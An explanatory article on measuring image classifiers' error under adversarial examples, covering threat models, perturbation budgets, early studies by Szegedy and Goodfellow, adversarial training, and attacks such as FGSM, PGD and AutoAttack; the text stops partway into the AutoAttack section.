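# Measuring a model's error on adversarial examples

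## What the measurement is and what it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might label a photograph "cat" or "truck", or an email "spam" or "legitimate". Most classifiers learn to do this from examples that people have already labelled. To test a classifier, developers run it on labelled examples that they held back from training. The share it gets wrong is called the clean error, because nobody has tampered with the inputs.

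An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong answer. The alteration can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial error is the share of all test inputs that the model gets wrong after an attacker has tried to alter each one within the stated limits. Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial error.

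Clean error is a poor guide to adversarial error. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. An ordinarily trained model on the list has a clean error of 5.22% but an adversarial error of 100%, so it misclassifies every picture under attack. The top-ranked model in April 2026 has a slightly worse clean error, 6.32%, but an adversarial error of only 26.29%.

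### The two errors as formulas

Call the classifier f, the test inputs x₁ to xₙ, and their true labels y₁ to yₙ. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. Then:

clean error = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1{ f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ }

adversarial error = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(xᵢ + δ) ≠ yᵢ }

In the second line, δ is the alteration, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this formula under the name "robust error", but averages over the whole population of inputs instead of a finite test set.

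The only real difference between the two formulas is the "max". Clean error averages over the unchanged inputs, while adversarial error averages over the worst permitted version of each input. A picture therefore counts as an error if even one of its huge number of permitted versions makes the classifier wrong. With a budget of zero, the attacker can change nothing and the second formula becomes the first, as *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out for its own version of the definition. Adversarial error can never be lower than clean error, because any input the model already gets wrong still counts as an error when the attacker leaves it alone, which is always within the budget.

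Nobody can try every δ, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that computing the worst case exactly is usually intractable. Testers instead run an attack, a search procedure that looks for a damaging δ, and count the errors it finds. An input counts as correct if the model was right about it and the attack fails to change that, even though the search may have missed a damaging δ.

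The leaderboard's top model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures when they are unaltered. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it misclassifies 2,629, so its error on adversarial examples is 26.29%. A stronger attack might raise that figure but cannot lower it, because those 2,629 failures already exist.

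### What the attacker may do

The tester has to begin with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Without limits on the attacker, the measurement is pointless, because the attacker could flip bits in the model's stored parameters or replace the picture altogether. Carlini and colleagues argue that a threat model is necessary even when security is not the motive, since a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. Critics have to keep to the threat model too. If a developer claims that a model withstands changes up to a certain size, a successful attack that uses some other kind of change does not refute the claim, though it may be well worth knowing about.

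The two main kinds of attack are untargeted, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer, and targeted, which succeed only if it gives a particular wrong answer, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Adversarial error as defined above is untargeted. Some applications need a narrower measure. For example, the makers of a malware detector may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and very little about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

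In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its workings, and anything in between is a gray-box attack. A black-box attacker may still be able to send the model inputs and see its answers, sometimes with a confidence score and sometimes only as a label. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and see white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case.

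Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with a white-box attacker, even though a black-box attacker is more realistic. They borrow their reason from cryptography, where designers assume that the enemy knows how the system works, because designs leak, and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. Robustness to all white-box attacks is also the stronger property, because a model that has it withstands every black-box attack as well, while the reverse does not hold.

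The last part is what the attacker is allowed to do. This measurement covers attackers who alter the inputs to a finished model. Corrupting the training data is called poisoning and requires a different test. For images, the attacker may usually change any of the pixels, but only by a small amount, which the tester has to define.

### Measuring the size of a change

For example, an attacker might change a grey image of three pixels from (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) to (0.23, 0.46, 0.90), where each number is a pixel's brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first pixel changes by 0.03, the second by 0.04 and the third not at all.

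The maximum-change distance, written L∞ and read "L-infinity", is the largest of these moves, 0.04. The Euclidean distance, written L2, is the straight-line distance. It is the square root of the sum of the squared moves, √(0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0) = 0.05.

The two measures can rank the same pair of changes differently. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The change above exceeds that budget because the second pixel moved by 0.04. Shifting all three pixels by the full 0.031 stays within the budget, even though the Euclidean size of that change is about 0.054, larger than that of the change above. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel a little, while an L2 budget lets the attacker put the whole change into one pixel if that works better. An L2 budget of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white.

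The gap between the two distances grows with the size of the image. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels, three colours each), and changing each of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.74. A value such as "ε = 0.5" is therefore meaningful only if the tester names the distance. Neither distance suits every problem. Carlini and colleagues note that for malware, the size of the change may not matter at all, as long as the altered program still does its damage.

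### The label has to stay the same

Both formulas compare the model's answer with yᵢ, the label of the original input. For altered inputs, this assumes that the alteration has not changed the right answer. If the attacker has redrawn a 3 as a 5, the formula counts the correct answer, "5", as an error.

A tester could avoid the assumption by comparing the model's answer with the true label of the altered input, and Diochnos and colleagues argue for this definition in general settings. But *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that labels for the altered inputs are usually unavailable. To get them, a tester would need people to look at every altered input. So most tests use the original label and rely on a small budget to keep it valid.

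Tramèr and colleagues showed that when the budget is too large, an edit within it can change the correct label. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.4, which some researchers had claimed their defences could withstand. One author edited 50 test digits by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit without changing any pixel by more than 0.4. Forty people then labelled a mixture of edited and untouched digits. For 88% of the edited digits, at least 70% of the people who judged them agreed on a new label.

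The researchers then tested a model with a mathematical proof that its accuracy on the test set would stay at 87% or better under any change within 0.4. On the hand-edited digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the model would keep giving the original answer, and changes within that budget often made the original answer wrong. When the budget is too large, the error count is therefore too low for models that ignore changes that matter and too high for models that notice them.

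With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid mid-grey, because every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. No classifier can beat guessing on a solid grey image, and Carlini and colleagues suggest treating any reported accuracy above chance at this budget as a sign of a broken test.

The standard budgets may be large enough to change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 altered pictures that their CIFAR-10 model had misclassified, all within 8/255. From the answers, they classed 727 as invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly looked like a different object. Dropping the invalid pictures from the test raised the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The 727 is a rough figure, because there were only three human judges, all from the research team, plus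 the language model GPT-4 as a fourth. Still, the result suggests that a noticeable part of the model's adversarial error comes from invalid test pictures rather than from the model.

A distance that always matched people's judgement would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could label any new input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Testers therefore have to use crude distances and check by eye that their perturbation budget is sensible.

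### Why anyone runs the test

Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons for measuring robustness, and the choice among them affects nearly everything above.

The most obvious reason to measure adversarial error is that somebody will attack the system, as spammers attack filters to get their mail delivered. The threat model should then describe the attackers, including what they can find out and what they can change, and small pixel changes may be irrelevant. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. A low adversarial error within 8/255 would have been weak evidence that the detector could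 withstand them. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness to small changes may not carry over to real attacks, but they add that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

A developer with no enemy in mind may also want to know how badly a system can fail. Random testing is poor at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of turning up a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure may find it, and if a strong attacker finds nothing, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by chance either. Whether the attacker is realistic hardly matters for this purpose. The tester should assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model and choose permitted changes that cover whatever the system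 could meet in use.

Finally, some researchers want to compare machines with people. Classifiers match or beat human accuracy on many clean test sets, but their accuracy collapses under changes that people barely notice, which suggests that the two work differently. This comparison depends heavily on the unchanged-label assumption, and it needs a human score, which may be below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would label about 90% of their altered pictures correctly, assuming that people would get every picture right that the model labeled correctly. If that estimate is roughly correct, a model with an adversarial error of 10% on this test would already match people.

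### The procedure in short

1. State the threat model: the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, with the distance and the budget ε where they apply. Check on a sample that people still give the altered inputs their original labels.
2. Attack every test input within those limits.
3. Count every input that the model gets wrong, including those it got wrong before the attack, and divide by the size of the whole test set.
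4. Report the result beside the clean error, together with the threat model and the attack.

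## What the first neural network studies measured

Two studies drew most researchers' attention to adversarial examples. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named them in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and let the attacker make changes of any size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, first set a limit on the size of the changes and then counted the model's errors within that limit, which is the measurement described above.

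According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), Szegedy's group began the 2013 study to see what a network had learned, not to test its security. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter the network's answer. They expected clear changes to the object or its background, but the changes were almost invisible. Biggio, Roli and their co-authors found much the same thing in 2013 while trying to get malicious files past detectors, and other researchers had been fooling simpler spam filters since 2004.

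### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues started with a picture x, whose m pixel values run from 0 to 1, and picked a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest change δ that would make the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white. This is a targeted attack. The researchers altered randomly chosen pictures of various things so that AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier, labeled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

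Finding the smallest change exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they settled for an approximation. They dropped the strict requirement that f answer l and minimised a sum instead:

c · |δ| + loss(x + δ, l)

The loss is large when the model gives the label l a low probability. The first term keeps the change small, the second favours changes that make the wrong label more likely, and c sets the balance between them. An optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS adjusts the pixels to lower the sum. The researchers repeated this for different values of c and found a small change that still produced the wrong label.

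This search can keep enlarging the change to an image, without limit, until the label flips. Each model's error on its own adversarial examples is therefore 100%, however robust the model is. The useful result is how large the changes had to be. The researchers measured this as the root-mean-square change, which is the square root of the average squared change per pixel. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so multiplying by √784 = 28 gives the Euclidean (L2) distance. The smallest average among the study's MNIST models was 0.058, which corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6.

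A tester who knows the size of the smallest damaging change for every test picture can calculate the adversarial error at any budget, because it is the share of pictures whose smallest change fits within that budget. But Szegedy and colleagues published only average sizes, which don't show how many pictures have a smallest change within a given budget. Their search was also approximate, so the true smallest changes may be smaller than the ones they found.

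Even so, the averages show that a model with lower error on clean images can be easier to fool. The researchers trained six models on MNIST. The one that needed the largest changes, 0.14 on average, was a crude linear classifier that got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong. A network with two hidden layers got only 1.64% wrong, but changes averaging 0.058 fooled it on every picture.

### Feeding one model's examples to another

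Szegedy and colleagues then fed the examples they had made for each model to the other five. The table below gives the share of pictures that each model got wrong. The three linear models differ only in their weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a model's weights small. The two networks have hidden layers of 100 and 200 units. The last model is a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. The first row, the error on unaltered pictures, comes from a separate table in the study.

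| Pictures | Linear, light decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, heavy decay | Network 100 | Network 200 | Auto-encoder | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Made for linear, light | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, medium | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, heavy | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
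| Made for network 100 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Made for network 200 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Random noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

Each row is a set of pictures, and each column is a model that classified them. The linear model with light decay misclassified 87.1% of the pictures that the researchers made to fool the model with medium decay. In the row above, the smaller network misclassified only 2% of the pictures made to fool the linear model with light decay.

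An attack's effect on a model is the rise in its error above the figure at the top of its column, which is its error on unaltered pictures. The heavily decayed linear model gets 21.1% of the pictures made for the smaller network wrong, but it also gets 21.2% of the unaltered pictures wrong, so the attack did not increase its error. The smaller network's 2% is a stronger result in that sense, because it is a rise from zero.

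Adversarial examples can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Examples made for the medium linear model fool the light one 87.1% of the time, but in the other direction the error is 11.7%, compared with 10% on unaltered pictures. One likely reason is that the medium model is harder to fool, so its examples need larger changes, averaging 0.1 compared with 0.062 for the light model's. The heavily decayed model's examples have the largest changes and transfer best. The error rates in the table therefore depend on both the similarity of the models and the size of the changes, and a fair comparison would hold the size fixed.

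The two noise rows are a control, to check whether any disturbance of this size would confuse the models. They show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in either network, even though it was larger than the adversarial changes that fooled each network on every picture. With three times as much noise, their error rates rose only to 5% and 4.3%. In one demonstration, a model still classified about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could barely read them.

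The noise rows also give a rough idea of how precise the table is. With the lighter noise, two of the linear models had error rates 1.7 and 2.9 points lower than on unaltered pictures. Noise is unlikely to have made the digits easier to read, so differences of two or three points are too small to rely on.

### Training pictures and test pictures

All the figures in the table come from pictures that the models had seen in training, so the two networks start from an error of 0%, although their errors on new digits were 1.64% and 1.54%. Using training pictures makes the effect of the attack easy to see, because every mistake the networks make must come from the attack. But the figures aren't adversarial errors in the sense defined above, which requires pictures held back from training.

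All six models learned from the same training set, so the examples may transfer only because the models picked up the same quirks from it. To check, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes on one half, and a third network, with the same layer sizes as the first, on the other half. This time they altered test digits, on which all three networks had a clean error of about 2%.

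On examples made for the first network, the second had an error of 26.2% and the third 5.9%. With random noise of about the same size, their errors were 2.6% and 2.4%. So a few of the examples transferred to a network trained on entirely different pictures.

The researchers then increased the size of the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, keeping their direction. The second network's error rose to 98% and the third's to 43%, while random noise of size 0.1 still produced errors below 3%. This casts doubt on the low transfer figures above. The smallest change that fools a model moves the picture only just past the boundary between two labels. Another model's boundary may be slightly further away, so the example fails to fool it, even though a slightly larger change in the same direction would have worked.

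Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should change the input as little as possible. Finding the smallest change that causes an error is a good way to study how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop there. Within whatever limits apply, an attacker would rather make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. For security evaluations, Biggio and Roli recommend raising the permitted change step by step and plotting the error at each step.

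### The fast gradient sign method

Szegedy and colleagues could not explain their results. They suggested that adversarial examples might lie in tiny pockets, each extremely unlikely to turn up by chance, but scattered so densely that almost every picture has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which occur everywhere on the number line even though a randomly chosen number is almost never rational.

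Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a much simpler cause, which also gave them a much faster attack. They began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Write w for the list of weights. If an attacker adds a change δ to the picture x, the new score is

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

so the attack moves the score by w · δ, the sum of each weight times the change in its pixel. Under an L∞ budget, no pixel may move by more than ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight by ε and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = ε · sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε times the size of its weight. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total is

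w · δ = ε · m · n

With the same budget ε, an attack can change the score more on an image with more pixels, because the small changes to each pixel all push the score in the same direction and add up. Suppose the average weight is 0.01 and ε is 0.25. On a 784-pixel digit, the attack changes the score by 0.25 × 0.01 × 784 = 1.96. On an image with 3,072 values, the same average weight and budget give a change of 7.68.

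The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. If each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. When all the weights are the same size, the typical shift in the score is ε · m · √n, which is 0.07 for the 784-pixel digit. The deliberate change shifts the score 28 times as much while moving each pixel by the same amount.

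A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that most networks are close enough, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly in order to make training easier. They therefore treated the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the picture. Let J(θ, x, y) be the cost, a number that grows as the network with weights θ gives less probability to the correct label y. Its gradient, written ∇ₓJ, lists how fast the cost rises as each pixel gets brighter. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played in the linear model:

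δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method. Suppose the gradient for the three-pixel grey image from the previous section, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), is (0.8, −0.002, 0.3), and the budget is 0.03. The attack keeps only the signs, (+, −, +), and moves every pixel by the full budget, to (0.23, 0.47, 0.93). It moves the second pixel as far as the others, even though that pixel hardly affects the cost function, because under an L∞ budget moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

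The method needs only one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward run through the network, as in ordinary training. The 2013 search needed a full optimisation for every picture. In the best-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after the method altered it with a budget of 0.007.

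### Errors within a fixed budget

With a budget, the error no longer has to be 100%, so measuring it is informative. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear model for choosing between two labels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the unaltered digits wrong and 99% of the altered ones wrong at ε = 0.25. Because the model is linear, the fast gradient sign method finds the most damaging change that the L∞ budget allows. The 99% is therefore the true adversarial error, while the figures for neural networks below are lower bounds.

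The other models had to tell all the classes apart:

| Model | Test pictures | ε | Error on adversarial examples | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, a linear model for several labels | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout, a deep network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

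Goodfellow and colleagues defend a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, by pointing out that MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white. After the attack, a black pixel is still at 0.25 or darker and a white one at 0.75 or brighter, and people can easily read the digits. The assumption that the label is unchanged therefore looks safe here, unlike at the budget of 0.4 discussed earlier.

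The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is harder to interpret because it applies to rescaled pixel values. Before training, the researchers rescaled the pictures so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. The budget therefore can't be compared directly with the 8/255 that later became standard, which applies to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

Maxout networks of this kind get about 1% of ordinary MNIST digits wrong, so their error rate under attack is roughly ninety times their clean error. The same attack also works on an ordinary convolutional network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used it with a budget of 0.3 on one such network for MNIST, and accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4%.

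The RBF network's units respond only to inputs close to patterns they have stored, so its confidence drops sharply on unfamiliar images. It made fewer mistakes than the others, but still misclassified more than half of the altered digits. Its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. A system that could reject low-confidence predictions would catch most of these mistakes, but in an error count they weigh the same as confident ones.

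Goodfellow and colleagues also used the measurement to test two rival ideas about the cause of adversarial examples. The first was that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in a group. They averaged the predictions of twelve maxout networks, and the group's error was 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve together and 87.9% when it targeted just one. The second idea was that a model that has learned what real digits look like would resist the attack. A model of this type had an error of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under attack. They tested only one example of each approach, so the results don't show that every model of either kind would fail.

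### Why one model's mistakes carry over

The linear account also offers an explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between models. If the direction of the change matters most, and different models learn similar weights from similar data, then a direction that causes errors in one model should cause errors in the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' wrong labels. They made adversarial examples against a deep maxout network and gave the ones that fooled it to a softmax model and an RBF network. When the softmax model was also wrong, it predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. When the RBF network, which is much less linear, was also wrong, it predicted the same digit as the maxout network 54.3% of the time.

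This is decent evidence that linear behaviour plays a part, though the researchers say that it does not account for every shared mistake. Later work has weakened the case further. Goodfellow's group worked with small pictures, and *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites a 2017 study that found the explanation did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

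Researchers still disagree about why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, but a tester can count errors without knowing the cause. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attribute the vulnerability to networks representing more concepts than their internal representation has dimensions, so that the concepts overlap and changing one affects others. In small artificial networks, they found that the transfer of adversarial examples rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute it to the enormous range of images that a network will confidently assign to a class such as "cat". In a standard CIFAR-10 network, that range extends in about 3,060 of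 the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of one class vary in only about 20, so any picture is close to something the network would call a cat.

### Training on adversarial examples

An obvious remedy for a model that fails on altered pictures is to train it on some of them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013 and brought a small network's error on unaltered pictures below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best standard technique they tried. But their search for altered pictures was too slow for large-scale use, and they did not report whether the network had become harder to fool.

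The fast gradient sign method made the remedy cheap. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to minimise the average of two costs, one for the ordinary picture and one for its altered version:

½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

The researchers made new altered pictures throughout training, so that the network always trained on examples aimed at its current weaknesses. This method is called adversarial training, and versions of it are still widely used.

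With adversarial training, the network's clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on a test set of 10,000 digits. The researchers then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network had a clean error of 1.14% without adversarial training and an average of 0.78% over five training runs with it.

The effect on adversarial examples was much larger. After describing the enlarged network, Goodfellow and colleagues report that the error at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, or about 7,150 fewer mistakes on the same 10,000 digits. The two models had nearly the same error on clean examples.

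"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether training on random noise would work as well as training on adversarial examples. One maxout network trained on digits with every pixel moved up or down by ε at random, and another on digits with every pixel moved by a random amount up to ε. Their errors on fast gradient sign attacks were 86.2% and 90.4%, practically the same as the 89.4% without any special training. Noise had already turned out to be a poor way to find a model's failures in 2013.

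Despite this improvement, the adversarially trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it made a mistake, so a user could not have spotted the remaining errors by looking for low confidence.

MNIST may also make any defence look stronger than it is. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) rounded the pixels towards black and white before passing them to an ordinary network. Without any adversarial training, the network's error was at most 11.4% under a multi-step white-box attack with a budget of up to 0.3. Rounding works because the digits are already nearly black and white, and there is no such easy trick for photographs.

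### How far to trust the 17.9%

The study itself contains evidence that 17.9% is too low. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each version of the network on examples made for the other. The original network had an error of 40.9% on examples made for the adversarially trained one, less than half its error under direct attack. But the adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% on examples made for the original, higher than the 17.9% from attacking it directly.

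Examples borrowed from another network should not cause more errors than a direct attack that finds the worst case, because a white-box attacker can use borrowed examples too. The borrowed examples caused an error of 19.6%, so the true adversarial error is at least that high, and it is higher if the direct attack succeeds on any other digits. The gap between the two attacks is under two percentage points, but Tramèr, Kurakin, Goodfellow and their co-authors later cited it as an early hint that adversarially trained models might remain vulnerable to black-box attacks.

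The 17.9% is the network's error under one quick attack, the same one it was trained against, and the study does not establish that the figure would hold against a stronger one. Later results give good reason to doubt that it would. *Learning More Robust Features with Adversarial Training* (2018) reports an adversarially trained MNIST network that got only 5.1% of digits wrong under the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.2, but 93.9% wrong when the attack took 20 steps of 0.01 instead of a single large one.

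## Running an attack strong enough to trust the result

A failed attack counts as a correct answer, so a weak attack can make a fragile model look robust. Any measured adversarial error, including the 17.9% in the previous section, is therefore only a lower bound on the true error.

Even weakening an attack slightly can raise the measured robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks and cut the number of search steps from 100 to 40, and its robust accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. If a model obstructs the attack, the gap can exceed 90 points.

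### Projected gradient descent

The usual starting point for a strong white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry and colleagues used in their 2017 study. It is the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. The fast method computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and jumps straight to the edge of the budget, where the gradient may point somewhere else entirely. PGD computes it again after every step:

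xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Proj moves the picture back inside the budget if the step has taken it outside. This version is for an L∞ budget.

For the three-pixel picture from earlier, (0.20, 0.50, 0.90), a budget of 0.03 allows the first pixel to range from 0.17 to 0.23, the second from 0.47 to 0.53 and the third from 0.87 to 0.93.

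1. Start: pick a random point within the budget, say (0.21, 0.48, 0.92).
2. Step: compute the gradient there. If its signs are (+, −, +) and the step size is 0.02, the picture moves to (0.23, 0.46, 0.94).
3. Project: the second and third pixels have left their ranges, so move each to the nearest permitted value. The picture is now (0.23, 0.47, 0.93).
4. Repeat: compute the gradient at the new point. If its signs are now (+, +, −), the step leads to (0.25, 0.49, 0.91), and projection brings that back to (0.23, 0.49, 0.91).
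5. Restart: if the model still gives the right answer after the last step, begin again from another random point.

After the third item, the picture is identical to the one the fast gradient sign method produced in the earlier example. That method stops there, but PGD continues, and the new gradient moves the second and third pixels back the other way.

Projection works differently under an L2 budget. If the Euclidean length of the whole change exceeds the budget, the attack shrinks every pixel's change by the same factor. For example, it shrinks a change of length 0.05 to 80% of its size to meet a budget of 0.04.

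The random start helps because the gradient at the original picture can be unusually misleading. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten starting points works well. A picture counts as an error if any run makes the model misclassify it, so restarts can raise the measured error but never lower it.

The number of steps an attack needs depends on the model. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. They test for convergence by doubling the number of steps. If the error rises, the attack had not converged. They also point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has no good reason to stop early.

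PGD also has a weakness that more steps won't fix, because it raises the loss J rather than the error itself. Suppose the correct label gets 40% of the probability and nine wrong labels share the rest equally. The loss is higher than if the correct label got 45% and one wrong label got 55%, but only the second case is an error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that common attacks overestimate robustness because of this mismatch. It also proposes a different objective, BETA, which gave the same robustness estimates as AutoAttack without restarts or a changing step size.

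### Gradient masking

PGD also depends on the gradient pointing toward adversarial examples. Gradient masking is a property of some models that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist.

A simple case is a model that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. Moving a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 has no effect on the answer, so the gradient is zero and the attack stays where it started. But moving a pixel from 0.48 to 0.51 turns it from black to white, and a few such flips, which are within the budget, may be enough to change the answer. The attack misses them because the gradient is also zero at 0.48.

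Masking can also arise by accident. When developers train a network on fast gradient sign examples, the training loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because its gradient near each picture comes to point in a useless direction, so that the attack no longer produces hard examples. The second outcome would explain why the MNIST network at the end of the previous section withstood a single large step but not twenty small ones.

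The fast gradient sign method is not enough by itself to test robustness. Carlini and colleagues note that its inventors meant it to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to measure their robustness, and that many defences stop it almost perfectly. They also warn against relying only on an attack that developers used in training, however strong, because the model may have adapted to that particular attack.

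An attacker can get around a masked gradient in several ways. If one component has no useful gradient, the attacker can run the real model forwards but replace that component with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, which is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For example, the output of a filter that removes noise is nearly the same as its input, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the filter were not there. If the model behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

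Other attacks don't need access to the model's gradient. Some estimate it by making small changes to the input and watching the confidence scores. The Boundary Attack needs only the final label. It moves along the border between right and wrong answers, looking for a point closer to the original picture. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but gradient-free attacks can take more than 100,000 queries. They also struggle against randomised models. Examples made against a different model can also get around gradient masking.

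### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Testers who choose their own attacks and settings can easily pick weak ones by accident. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that the search has converged, and the variety of its attacks.

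The first attack, APGD-CE, is PGD on the usual loss function, cross-entropy, except that it adjusts the step size automatically, so testers don't have to choose the setting they most easily get wrong.

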